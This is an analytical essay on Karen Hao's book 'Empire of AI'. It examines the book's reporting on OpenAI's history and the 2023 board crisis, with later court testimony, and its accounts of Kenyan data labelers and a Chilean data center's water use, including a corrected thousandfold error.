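# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI": its account of OpenAI and its central arguments

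## The book and how it was reported

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a nonfiction book by the American journalist Karen Hao, published by Penguin Press on May 20, 2025. It combines a history of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with an argument about the wider AI industry. Hao's thesis is that the leading AI companies behave as colonial empires did: they take data, land, energy and water, rely on cheap labor, gain control over what researchers study, and justify this by a mission to benefit humanity. She does not accuse them of the overt violence of colonial rule.

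Hao's 496-page book moves between OpenAI's offices and the countries where the industry finds its labor, land and water. *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, which reprints part of the prologue, describes her reporting on five continents. She met people in Colombia and Kenya who had turned to labeling data for AI companies during an economic crisis, and local politicians and activists in Arizona and Chile who worried that data centers would use up scarce water.

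Hao first wanted to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, she told Justin Hendrix in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). She chose OpenAI while mapping out the book because so long a story needed a backbone. That choice required a second body of reporting, inside the company, to find out which decisions its people had made and how those decisions had affected everyone else. In the book she calls OpenAI's story "a prism through which to see far beyond this one company."

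### OpenAI and its technology

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hao said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that economically valuable work is what people do to get paid, so she reads the definition as a commitment to automating jobs.

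ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Software then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue almost any passage, including a question, which it continues with a plausible reply. Training text from the internet contains hate speech and descriptions of abuse, which a model can reproduce. Companies therefore pay data workers to label, write or review text and images, both to train models and to build filters for them.

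Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict how much a model's error will fall as its size, data or compute grows. For a company with money to spend, these formulas make research more like a purchase, since spending more should produce a better model.

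Hao cites a report that GPT-4 was, by one measure, more than fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, which OpenAI had released five years earlier. Scaling connects the two halves of her book, because each larger model needs more text, chips and electricity, which OpenAI has to obtain. Hao attributes the pursuit of scale to thousands of choices by the people who had the power to make them, and insists that it was not inevitable. She argues that smaller models and other kinds of AI could meet many of society's needs.

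### From a three-day visit to a book

Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT and worked briefly at a technology startup before becoming a journalist. By 2019 she was writing about AI for *MIT Technology Review*, where an editor suggested a profile of OpenAI. She told Carole Cadwalladr in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (2026) that she got the assignment because OpenAI was serious enough to merit a profile but not the magazine's senior AI reporter. She was early in her career, and Penguin Random House's page for *Empire of AI* says she thought at first that OpenAI were "the good guys."

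Hao spent three days at OpenAI in August 2019. Her first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Early on, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on artificial general intelligence when the money could do good elsewhere. She meant it as an easy question, but she remembers Brockman pausing for about twelve seconds. OpenAI also closely controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to, which would have been ordinary at a company but surprised her at a nonprofit that advertised its openness.

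Besides the visit, the research included nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts, according to a passage of the profile quoted in a forum thread, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. The profile appeared in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) picked out its main finding, "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates" in private. OpenAI professed transparency and collaboration but kept secrets and competed hard. It also disclaimed commercial aims, although it had just taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

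OpenAI's leaders disliked the article. Hao later learned that Altman had written to the staff about it. She told Cadwalladr that he said the piece was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only give the reporter more attention. She told Democracy Now! that the company then refused to speak to her for three years, but she told Cadwalladr that it had permanently barred her from interviewing its people. The three-year period fits the rest of her account better, since OpenAI sent her a comment for a later front-page story in *The Wall Street Journal* about data workers in Kenya.

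In her reporting on other companies from 2019 onward, Hao kept finding cases in which firms from rich countries went to poorer ones for cheap labor, or for data that privacy law protected less well. Facial recognition companies, for instance, were gathering images of Black faces in South Africa while critics were attacking their products for making more errors on dark skin. Hao gathered such cases into a series for *MIT Technology Review* called "AI Colonialism." She told Hendrix the series was from 2021, but 2022 is more likely, because she recalls in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* that she had just written it when she began to think about a book in mid-2022.

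The release of ChatGPT that November settled the matter. Hao thought the public debate about it lacked context, and that it represented a way of building AI that made the patterns in her series much worse. The book's central idea is therefore older than most of its reporting on OpenAI. Because Hao started with the thesis and then looked for a company to illustrate it, a reader can fairly ask whether the material always fits.

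Hao was already working on the book when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she was in the middle of an interview when the news broke. She and Charlie Warzel wrote an account of the crisis for *The Atlantic* that drew on ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* reported at the time. She finished the manuscript in January 2025.

Hao used to believe that OpenAI had started with good intentions and lost them. She told Big Think that she now thinks Altman and Musk wanted from the beginning to dominate AI development in Google's place, and that the nonprofit mission gave them a good story to tell. This is her judgment about their motives, and others can interpret the same early history more charitably.

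### Whom Hao interviewed

The book, as quoted in C-VILLE Weekly, draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large collection of correspondence and documents. Some accounts give 300 as the number of people interviewed rather than the number of interviews. Part of the material comes from Hao's seven years of earlier reporting for *MIT Technology Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic*.

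More than 90 of Hao's 260 interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees. About 40 more had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. That leaves nearly half who belonged to neither group. Big Think describes all 260 as "employed by or close to the company." This cannot be right, because the book also draws on Chilean water activists and Kenyan data workers.

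Ninety sources is a large number for a company as guarded as OpenAI, and nine times as many as Hao and Warzel had for their 2023 article. Some still worked there when they talked to her. Hao told Hendrix that some of the people she spoke to love Altman and some hate him. She also had documents. The Nation (2025) singles out company memos and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, and calls the resulting picture of OpenAI "forensic and comprehensive."

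### What the company's refusal does to the evidence

Altman did not give Hao an interview. OpenAI did not answer NPR's request for comment, according to the broadcaster's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025). Just before publication, Altman posted on social media that some books about him were coming out and recommended the two he had participated in, without naming Hao's. Hao told Big Think that only three such books existed, so he was in effect telling people to skip hers, and that the post brought it a good deal of attention. OpenAI had not responded in any other way by the time of that interview in late 2025.

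Hao does not regard the loss of access as a handicap. She argues that technology companies feed information to reporters who repeat the story the companies want, and that struggling publications depend on the scoops. In her view, being shut out early forced her to find other ways to get information. The size of her source list lends this some support. But the lack of access also left a gap in her reporting that affects some parts of the book much more than others.

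The best-supported parts of the book rest on memos and Slack messages. A written message shows what someone said and when, whatever the leaker's motives, although the leaker still chooses which messages a reporter sees. For private conversations, Hao has to rely on what participants remember, and much of her case against Altman's character depends on such recollections. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes her as writing that several senior executives had described his conduct as "abuse and manipulation," and that most of them had stressed his lack of honesty. Several witnesses are better than one, but Altman's version of those exchanges is missing, and some of the witnesses had been on the other side of a bitter dispute.

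Hao's evidence is especially limited when she explains why OpenAI's leaders kept something secret or hurried a product out, because she often has to rely on what they told their staff or what the staff concluded. Since the company stayed silent, readers can't tell whether it had a better explanation. This is less of a problem in the reporting from Kenya and Chile, where data workers and residents could describe their own circumstances without OpenAI's permission.

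Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, published on the same day as *Empire of AI*, offers a partial check on Hao's account. Hagey, a journalist, interviewed Altman, his family and his friends. The Economist's review, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, calls her book "the authorised version," though no hagiography, and says that OpenAI's distance from Hao "gives her account more bite." Despite this difference in access, Transformer found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. This agreement is limited evidence because Hao and Hagey drew on many of the same sources, but it makes Hao's account hard to dismiss as the grievance of a reporter whom OpenAI had excluded.

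### Reception and later editions

Most reviewers admired the reporting. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia and former White House official, reviewed the two books together in *The New York Times* and found Hao's broader and more critical. Hendrix quotes him calling it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley." Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment" of the industry. Hao's own page for the book, *Empire of AI*, lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* among the publications that named it a best book of the year. It won the 2025 National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction and, in 2026, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism.

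The British Penguin paperback, on sale by May 2026, has a different subtitle, *Inside the Reckless Race for Total Domination*, which refers to the race between companies instead of naming Altman. The best-known correction to the text concerns a data center in Chile, whose water use the first edition overstated by a factor of about 1,000. Hao acknowledged the mistake in late 2025, some months before the National Book Critics Circle announced its award.

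## OpenAI from its founding to the firing and return of Sam Altman

Hao describes a company gradually losing its mission. In 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to share their research and to work free of commercial pressure. Eight years later the company kept its methods secret, sold access to its models and nearly collapsed in a dispute over its chief executive's honesty. Much of this story relied on unnamed sources when the book came out, but several of the central figures have since testified under oath, so readers can now check her account of the crisis in some detail.

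### From nonprofit to Microsoft's partner

The founders' first serious quarrel was about money and control. By 2017 they had concluded that AGI would cost far more than donors were likely to give, and began to discuss a for-profit company. Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Altman later testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his company Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk left the board in 2018.

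Altman's ambition puzzled his colleagues. Hao quotes a 2017 message in which Sutskever told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting the CEO title had changed, and asked, "Is AGI *truly* your primary motivation?" The message appears in *Sam Altman's track record of manipulation*, a forum post that collects passages from the book. The message is good evidence for Hao's view that personal ambition and the mission were mixed up from early on, because Sutskever wrote it directly to Altman six years before they fell out.

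In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI defended this structure at trial in 2026, arguing that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough capital to build advanced AI, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That is probably true of the kind of AI OpenAI had chosen to build, but Hao objects to that choice.

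Hao reports that the terms of the Microsoft deal stunned OpenAI's safety researchers, because Altman had promised Microsoft access to more of the company's technology than they had understood from him. The deal did include a limit, which Altman called the "sufficient AGI clause." Once OpenAI reached sufficient AGI, it would stop sharing its intellectual property. But by 2024 he was saying that reaching AGI was "going to be a continual thing" with no clean cutoff, which would make the clause a weak safeguard because it depended on identifying a particular moment.

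A similar dispute followed in 2020 over the release of GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. Hao writes that Altman had made each decision "a foregone conclusion" while persuading dissenters that they had a real say. In her account, employees could appeal to the mission when they objected, but this gave them no power over the outcome. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

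Sutskever's account of the split suggests that Amodei was fighting for control as well as over safety. In a later memo to OpenAI's directors, Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, though he has since admitted that he did not know their exact terms.

### Altman and Sutskever

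Hao portrays Altman as a gifted persuader who remembers what people want and lets them think they will get it. One person who worked with him for several years told her that colleagues felt they were making progress with him, then realized they were "just running in place." She traces the habit to Loopt, the location-sharing startup he ran before OpenAI, where he sometimes lied about trivial details. He then led Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups. When he moved to OpenAI in 2019, he publicized his new role as Y Combinator's chairman, although its partners had not agreed to it.

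This habit helped him keep rival groups at OpenAI working together, because each could believe that he was on its side. Before the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, Altman privately told the safety staff that they were right and that the company should invest more in their research. He also privately pressed the staff who turned research into products to keep going.

Hagey's biography contains similar stories. Senior managers at Loopt, she reports, complained to its board that Altman sometimes said things that weren't true, as Transformer's review notes. She also quotes a Y Combinator partner who defends him as a moral man who avoids conflict and sometimes moves so fast "that he breaks trust." This more charitable reading fits many of the same facts, since someone who hates to refuse people will often tell different people different things. It is lying only if Altman knew what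 he said was false, and few of Hao's anecdotes from his early career show that he did.

Sutskever is a very different figure in the book. He was an early believer in scaling, and by 2023 he thought AGI was close. He had spent most of his time making models more capable, but now he spent half of it on safety. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* excerpts an article Hao adapted from the book, including a scene from that summer in which Sutskever explained his plans to new researchers. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told them. He said governments would want the technology and its makers would need protection, and added that going in would be optional. Two other people confirmed to Hao that he often mentioned a bunker. At a company retreat, he also burned an effigy representing an AI whose goals had diverged from those of its makers.

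These scenes can mislead readers about why Sutskever turned against Altman. Hao's sources said he also worried that Altman's behavior was slowing research, as well as making sound decisions about safety impossible. He wanted OpenAI to reach AGI and had come to doubt it could under Altman.

### The rush after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made these tensions much worse. In their 2023 article for The Atlantic, Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, was working on a chatbot. They hurried to release their own first, as a modest research preview. Employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

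Altman and Brockman pushed for more commercial products, while Sutskever worried that OpenAI was neglecting the nonprofit's mission. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 frustrated the alignment team, which was trying to make models follow instructions and stop producing toxic or false statements. In Hao's account, this was when commercial growth began to overwhelm the people whose job was to slow it down.

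### The five days in November 2023 as Hao tells them

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and it could dismiss the chief executive.

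Two of the complaints against Altman involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. At a day-long meeting in 2022, Altman told the directors about the strong safety procedures for GPT-4. Afterwards an employee mentioned to an independent director that Microsoft had already given the model to some users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Altman had not told the directors this during the meeting.

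The second episode, in 2023, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that he thought the legal team had cleared it to skip the review. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw that team, and he had no idea where Altman had got that impression. Hao also reports that Altman had not told the board that he was the sole owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund.

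Murati had tried to give Altman detailed criticism of his management, and in Hao's account he responded by freezing her out. She and Sutskever took their concerns to the independent directors. Sutskever told them he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI." Fortune (2025) pointed out that Hao assigns much of the responsibility for what followed to these two executives. Hagey also concludes that they, not the independent directors, set the firing in motion.

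A dispute about Toner led to the crisis. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Toner said Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). In Hao's account, he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, which McCauley had not said. Hao writes that the directors had caught him "red-handed." When they confronted him about it during the crisis, he mumbled, "Well, I thought you could have said that. I don't know."

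On November 16 the three independent directors and Sutskever voted on a video call to fire Altman, and they told him the next day. He asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, but within hours he was fighting the decision. The board announced only that he had not been "consistently candid." Employees heard the news at about the same time as the public. Hao reports that Sutskever and Murati would not give a real explanation at an all-staff meeting.

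Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, signed a letter threatening to accept. Some of them feared losing a chance to sell OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars. Sutskever saw that the company might collapse and pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

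Hao concludes that "OpenAI today has become everything that it said it would not be." She sees the crisis as a power struggle among a very small elite over a technology that affects everyone. It exposed the weakness of OpenAI's structure, because the directors' legal authority was of little use once the staff and Microsoft opposed them. But the board also damaged its own case by refusing to explain its decision, and Hao's account leaves open whether a better-prepared board could have won.

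### What later testimony confirms

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on October 1, 2025. Sutskever said that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for evidence, and that he had written them a 52-page memo. It began with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. At the time, Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman.

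This confirms the core of Hao's account of Sutskever, and Reuters's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he repeated the main points at the trial in May 2026. Hao describes his loss of faith in Altman as it stood in the middle of 2023, but Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. His doubts therefore went back to about the time of ChatGPT's release, too early for the rush that followed to have caused them. He said he had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

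In the same deposition, Sutskever confirmed Hagey's report that he had been waiting for the balance on the board to shift, but denied her claim that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had thought they would not feel strongly about it either way. That was also a serious misjudgment, and it helps explain why the directors had no plan for a revolt.

Murati's testimony is the most important confirmation, because the story about GPT-4 Turbo depends on what Altman said to her. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She also agreed that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each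 other, and said he had "not always" been honest with her by the fall of 2023.

Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. There is now strong evidence that Altman gave Murati false information, but it does not show that OpenAI released an unreviewed model as a result. Hagey's account supports the board's other safety complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

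Toner testified that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her testimony closely matches Hao's account. The firing is so hard to judge because the directors had many modest complaints, none of them decisive.

### What is new or disputed

According to Sutskever's evidence, the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei on the weekend after the firing about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, although he did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Altman's defenders can fairly say that the board's willingness to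 consider handing the company to a competitor shows it had thought about more than Altman's honesty.

Documents from the trial also complicate Murati's role. She and Sutskever supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she privately supported his removal at first, yet she was in touch with him about a possible return while she was interim chief executive. She said she backed his return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. This does not mean she had withdrawn her complaints. Sutskever similarly testified that he had signed the letter supporting Altman to save the company.

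In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They drew on memos by Sutskever and others by Dario Amodei, and described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations," according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's memos are valuable because he had left OpenAI long before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots, so the two sets of complaints have partly separate origins. But Amodei runs a company that competes with Altman's. In an interview with Decoder, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow credited Hagey and Hao for their work but said that no definitive account had existed.

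### The case for Altman

Altman rejected the accusations when he testified on May 12, 2026. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). He attributed some of the conflict to "misunderstandings" and criticized how the board had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The same updates quote him on his intentions, the hardest part of the case against him to prove: "I was not trying to deceive the board."

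His lawyers had a stronger argument in how Sutskever compiled the memo. Sutskever said most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but he got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Kwon about the legal team's supposed approval or to several other people he named, and he testified that doing so had not occurred to him. He had suggested people for the directors to interview but did not know whether the directors had contacted them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

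Sutskever also thought the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. He called Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI board member, and at one point he had supported removing her. Altman therefore had a defensible reason to want Toner removed, whatever he said about McCauley to achieve it.

These are good criticisms of the memo, and they leave its claim about Y Combinator with very little support. They weaken the claims about Altman's conduct at OpenAI much less. Murati has now given her own testimony under oath, Toner dealt with Altman directly as a director, and some of the screenshots showed Altman's own messages. Sutskever had little financial reason to harm the company, since his stake was worth about $7 billion when he testified, although he too now runs a rival AI firm.

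Altman can also point to an outside review. After his return, a committee led by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the firing. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and had concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The lawyers also found that the board had acted within its discretion, and that concerns about product safety had not caused its decision. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But OpenAI released only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers treated particular incidents. And the conclusion that the directors did not have to fire Altman does not rule out that he misled them.

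### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe," as Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported. The jurors did not have to decide that, because on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

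The verdict is a legal victory for OpenAI, but it has no bearing on Altman's candor. The jurors decided when Musk's time to sue had run out, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Even a ruling on that question would have concerned the use of a charity's assets, and neither outcome would have settled whether Altman misled his directors in 2023.

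## Data work in Kenya and data centers in Chile and Uruguay

Hao's reporting on Kenya, Chile and Uruguay relies on public records and on what workers and residents told her. Their accounts are hard to verify, but anyone can recalculate the figures in the records, and one that Hao used was badly wrong.

### Kenya: reading the worst of the internet

OpenAI built a filter to catch the descriptions of rape and child abuse that its models could reproduce. The filter is itself an AI model that learns from labeled examples, which have to include realistic descriptions of abuse. A data worker reads each passage and assigns it to a category, such as sexual content or violence, following written instructions. The filter then scores the same passage for each category, and software adjusts the filter to bring its scores closer to the worker's label, much as in the training of a language model. After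 many thousands of examples, the filter can score text that nobody has labeled. The company chooses a threshold and blocks text that scores above it, either in a model's answers or in planned training data.

In 2021 OpenAI gave this work to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi. Mophat Okinyi worked on the sexual content team, handling about 15,000 texts a month for less than $13 a day. Some of the material came from the internet, and Hao reports that OpenAI prompted its own models to write more. Okinyi told Hao that the work made him anxious and withdrawn, and that he could not bring himself to explain it to his wife. She eventually left him, taking her daughter, and said he had become a different man.

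Billy Perrigo had first reported on the contracts in *TIME* in January 2023. He wrote that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama countered that workers read about 70 passages a shift, that they earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that counseling was available. It also said the $12.50 had to cover its other costs. OpenAI called the work a necessary step in making its systems safer. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

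Hao, who first wrote about Okinyi for *The Wall Street Journal* later in 2023, adds a named worker and describes how the job affected his home life. His pay fits *TIME*'s report, since $13 for a nine-hour shift is about $1.44 an hour. But his workload comes to roughly 700 texts per working day, nearly three times the highest number in *TIME* and ten times Sama's figure. Okinyi was a quality analyst who checked other people's labels, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody can prove how much the job contributed to the end of his marriage, but his account of psychological harm closely matches what Perrigo's sources had said independently.

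Hao describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan migrant in Colombia who planned her days around a data-labeling platform because well-paid tasks could appear and disappear at any hour.

### Chile: the thousandfold error

In 2019 Google sought approval for a data center in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. MOSACAT, a local group that campaigns on water, read all 347 pages of the company's filing with Chile's environmental agency and found that the data center would use an estimated 169 liters of drinking water a second to cool its servers. Chile was then nine years into a severe drought, and the group began a long campaign against the project.

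Hao wanted to convey how much water this was. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, helped her check a figure for the residents' own use, which came from a freedom of information request to SMAPA, the municipal water service. The calculation in her endnotes has two steps:

- 169 liters a second, over a year, is 5,329,584,000 liters.
- 5,329,584,000 divided by 5,097,946, the residents' use in 2019, is 1,045.

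The first edition therefore said that the data center could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos. But SMAPA's figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

Dividing the water figure by the population shows the mistake. If 88,000 people had shared 5,097,946 liters over a year, each would have had about 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. With the right unit, each had about 159 liters a day, which is ordinary household use. In the comments where Hao and Masley discussed the figure, a reader pointed out another sign of the error in the same chapter of the book, which equates the water use of a Google data center planned for Uruguay with that of just 55,000 people.

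Andy Masley, who runs a Washington organization linked to the effective altruism movement, challenged the number in November 2025. He guessed correctly that someone had confused liters with cubic meters (Masley, 2025). Hao replied that the figure had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her collaborator had asked SMAPA whether the unit was wrong, but the agency never answered. They then asked Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the number, so they kept it. Masley answered that only the original request had mentioned liters and that the figures in SMAPA's reply had no unit.

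Hao had doubts about the figure, so she was not careless, but she looked for people to confirm it when simple arithmetic would have ruled it out. Her fact-checkers also missed the error. In a December 17 post, Hao (2025) took full responsibility and acknowledged that a sense check would have prevented it. The corrected sentence says that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos."

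### How much water the site would have used

Masley's second objection, which Hao does not accept, is that the 169 liters a second was the most Google could draw, and that companies ask for enough to cover the worst case, with every server running on the hottest days. For a more realistic figure, he looked at Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw about the same amount. They used 275 million gallons in a year, or about 20 percent of their limit.

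The result depends heavily on which of these two figures is used. It also depends on what the figure is compared with, because SMAPA's network serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighboring areas and supplied 54.1 billion liters in 2019.

| Cerrillos data center | At the permitted maximum | At 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Water per year | 5.33 billion liters | 1.07 billion liters |
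| Compared with Cerrillos's residential use | 105 percent | 21 percent |
| Compared with the wider system's supply | 10 percent | 2 percent |

Masley gives 3 percent for the wider system, partly because of an error. He rounds the site's likely use up to 3.8 million liters a day, which is about 1.39 billion liters a year, but he writes 1.77 billion. The correct annual total is 2.6 percent of the supply. Using his 20 percent ratio without rounding up gives 2 percent.

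Hao keeps the maximum for two reasons. Researchers have not agreed on how far to discount such figures, so she thinks any discount for an unbuilt site would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, for example, Amazon applied to raise the authorized water consumption of three existing data centers by 48 percent, citing rising temperatures and more frequent heat waves.

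Her first reason is a fair answer to Masley's exact percentage, since he took it from a single place. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that a data center's water needs depend on the climate, the cooling technology and the sources of its electricity. But the site would probably have used much less than its limit. That limit comes to about 3.9 million gallons a day, while the Google data center that consumed the most water in 2024, in Iowa, averaged about 2.7 million a day. Hao's phrase "could use" is accurate, but the corrected sentence still doesn't make clear that the figure is a maximum, as "up to" would have.

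The source of the water matters as well as the amount. Hao writes that the site would have drawn on Cerrillos's public supply, but Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, describes the 169 liters as groundwater, and the legal dispute concerned the Santiago Central aquifer. Water drawn from a well should be compared with the rate at which the aquifer refills, which neither Hao nor Masley gives.

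### What became of the Cerrillos project

Chile approved Google's data center in 2020, but residents challenged the decision. In February 2024 an environmental court found that the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer, which supplies much of the population and is vulnerable to long droughts. Google gave up its permit that year and said it would start over with an air-cooled design. The ruling and Google's decision both came before Hao's book, and neither was based on her mistaken comparison.

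The new design has 63 air-cooling units that use no water, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). The $200 million site would cover 23 hectares. On October 16, 2026, Chile's environmental assessment service decided that the project did not need an environmental assessment. BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) also reported the decision.

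The exemption depended partly on a recent rule change, which raised the amount of flammable material above which a project needs an assessment from 80 tonnes to 1,000. Google plans to store about 696 tonnes of diesel for 44 backup generators. The generators could produce about 120 megawatts, far above the 3 megawatts at which a power plant needs an assessment, but the agency accepted that they would run only as backup.

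MOSACAT still opposes the project. In November 2026 it told a committee of the regional council that the site would bring noise and extra heat, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). It also objected to the site's water use, though this objection is much weaker now that the cooling system needs no water. However, air cooling generally uses more electricity than water cooling.

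The exemption also makes it harder for residents to examine the project. MOSACAT found the 169-liter figure in a long environmental filing, and Google no longer has to submit such a filing for the new site.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's second correction concerns AI's worldwide water use. The first edition said that by 2027 AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year, half of what the UK consumes annually. She based this on *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper by Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang and colleagues, which she attributes to researchers at the University of California, Riverside.

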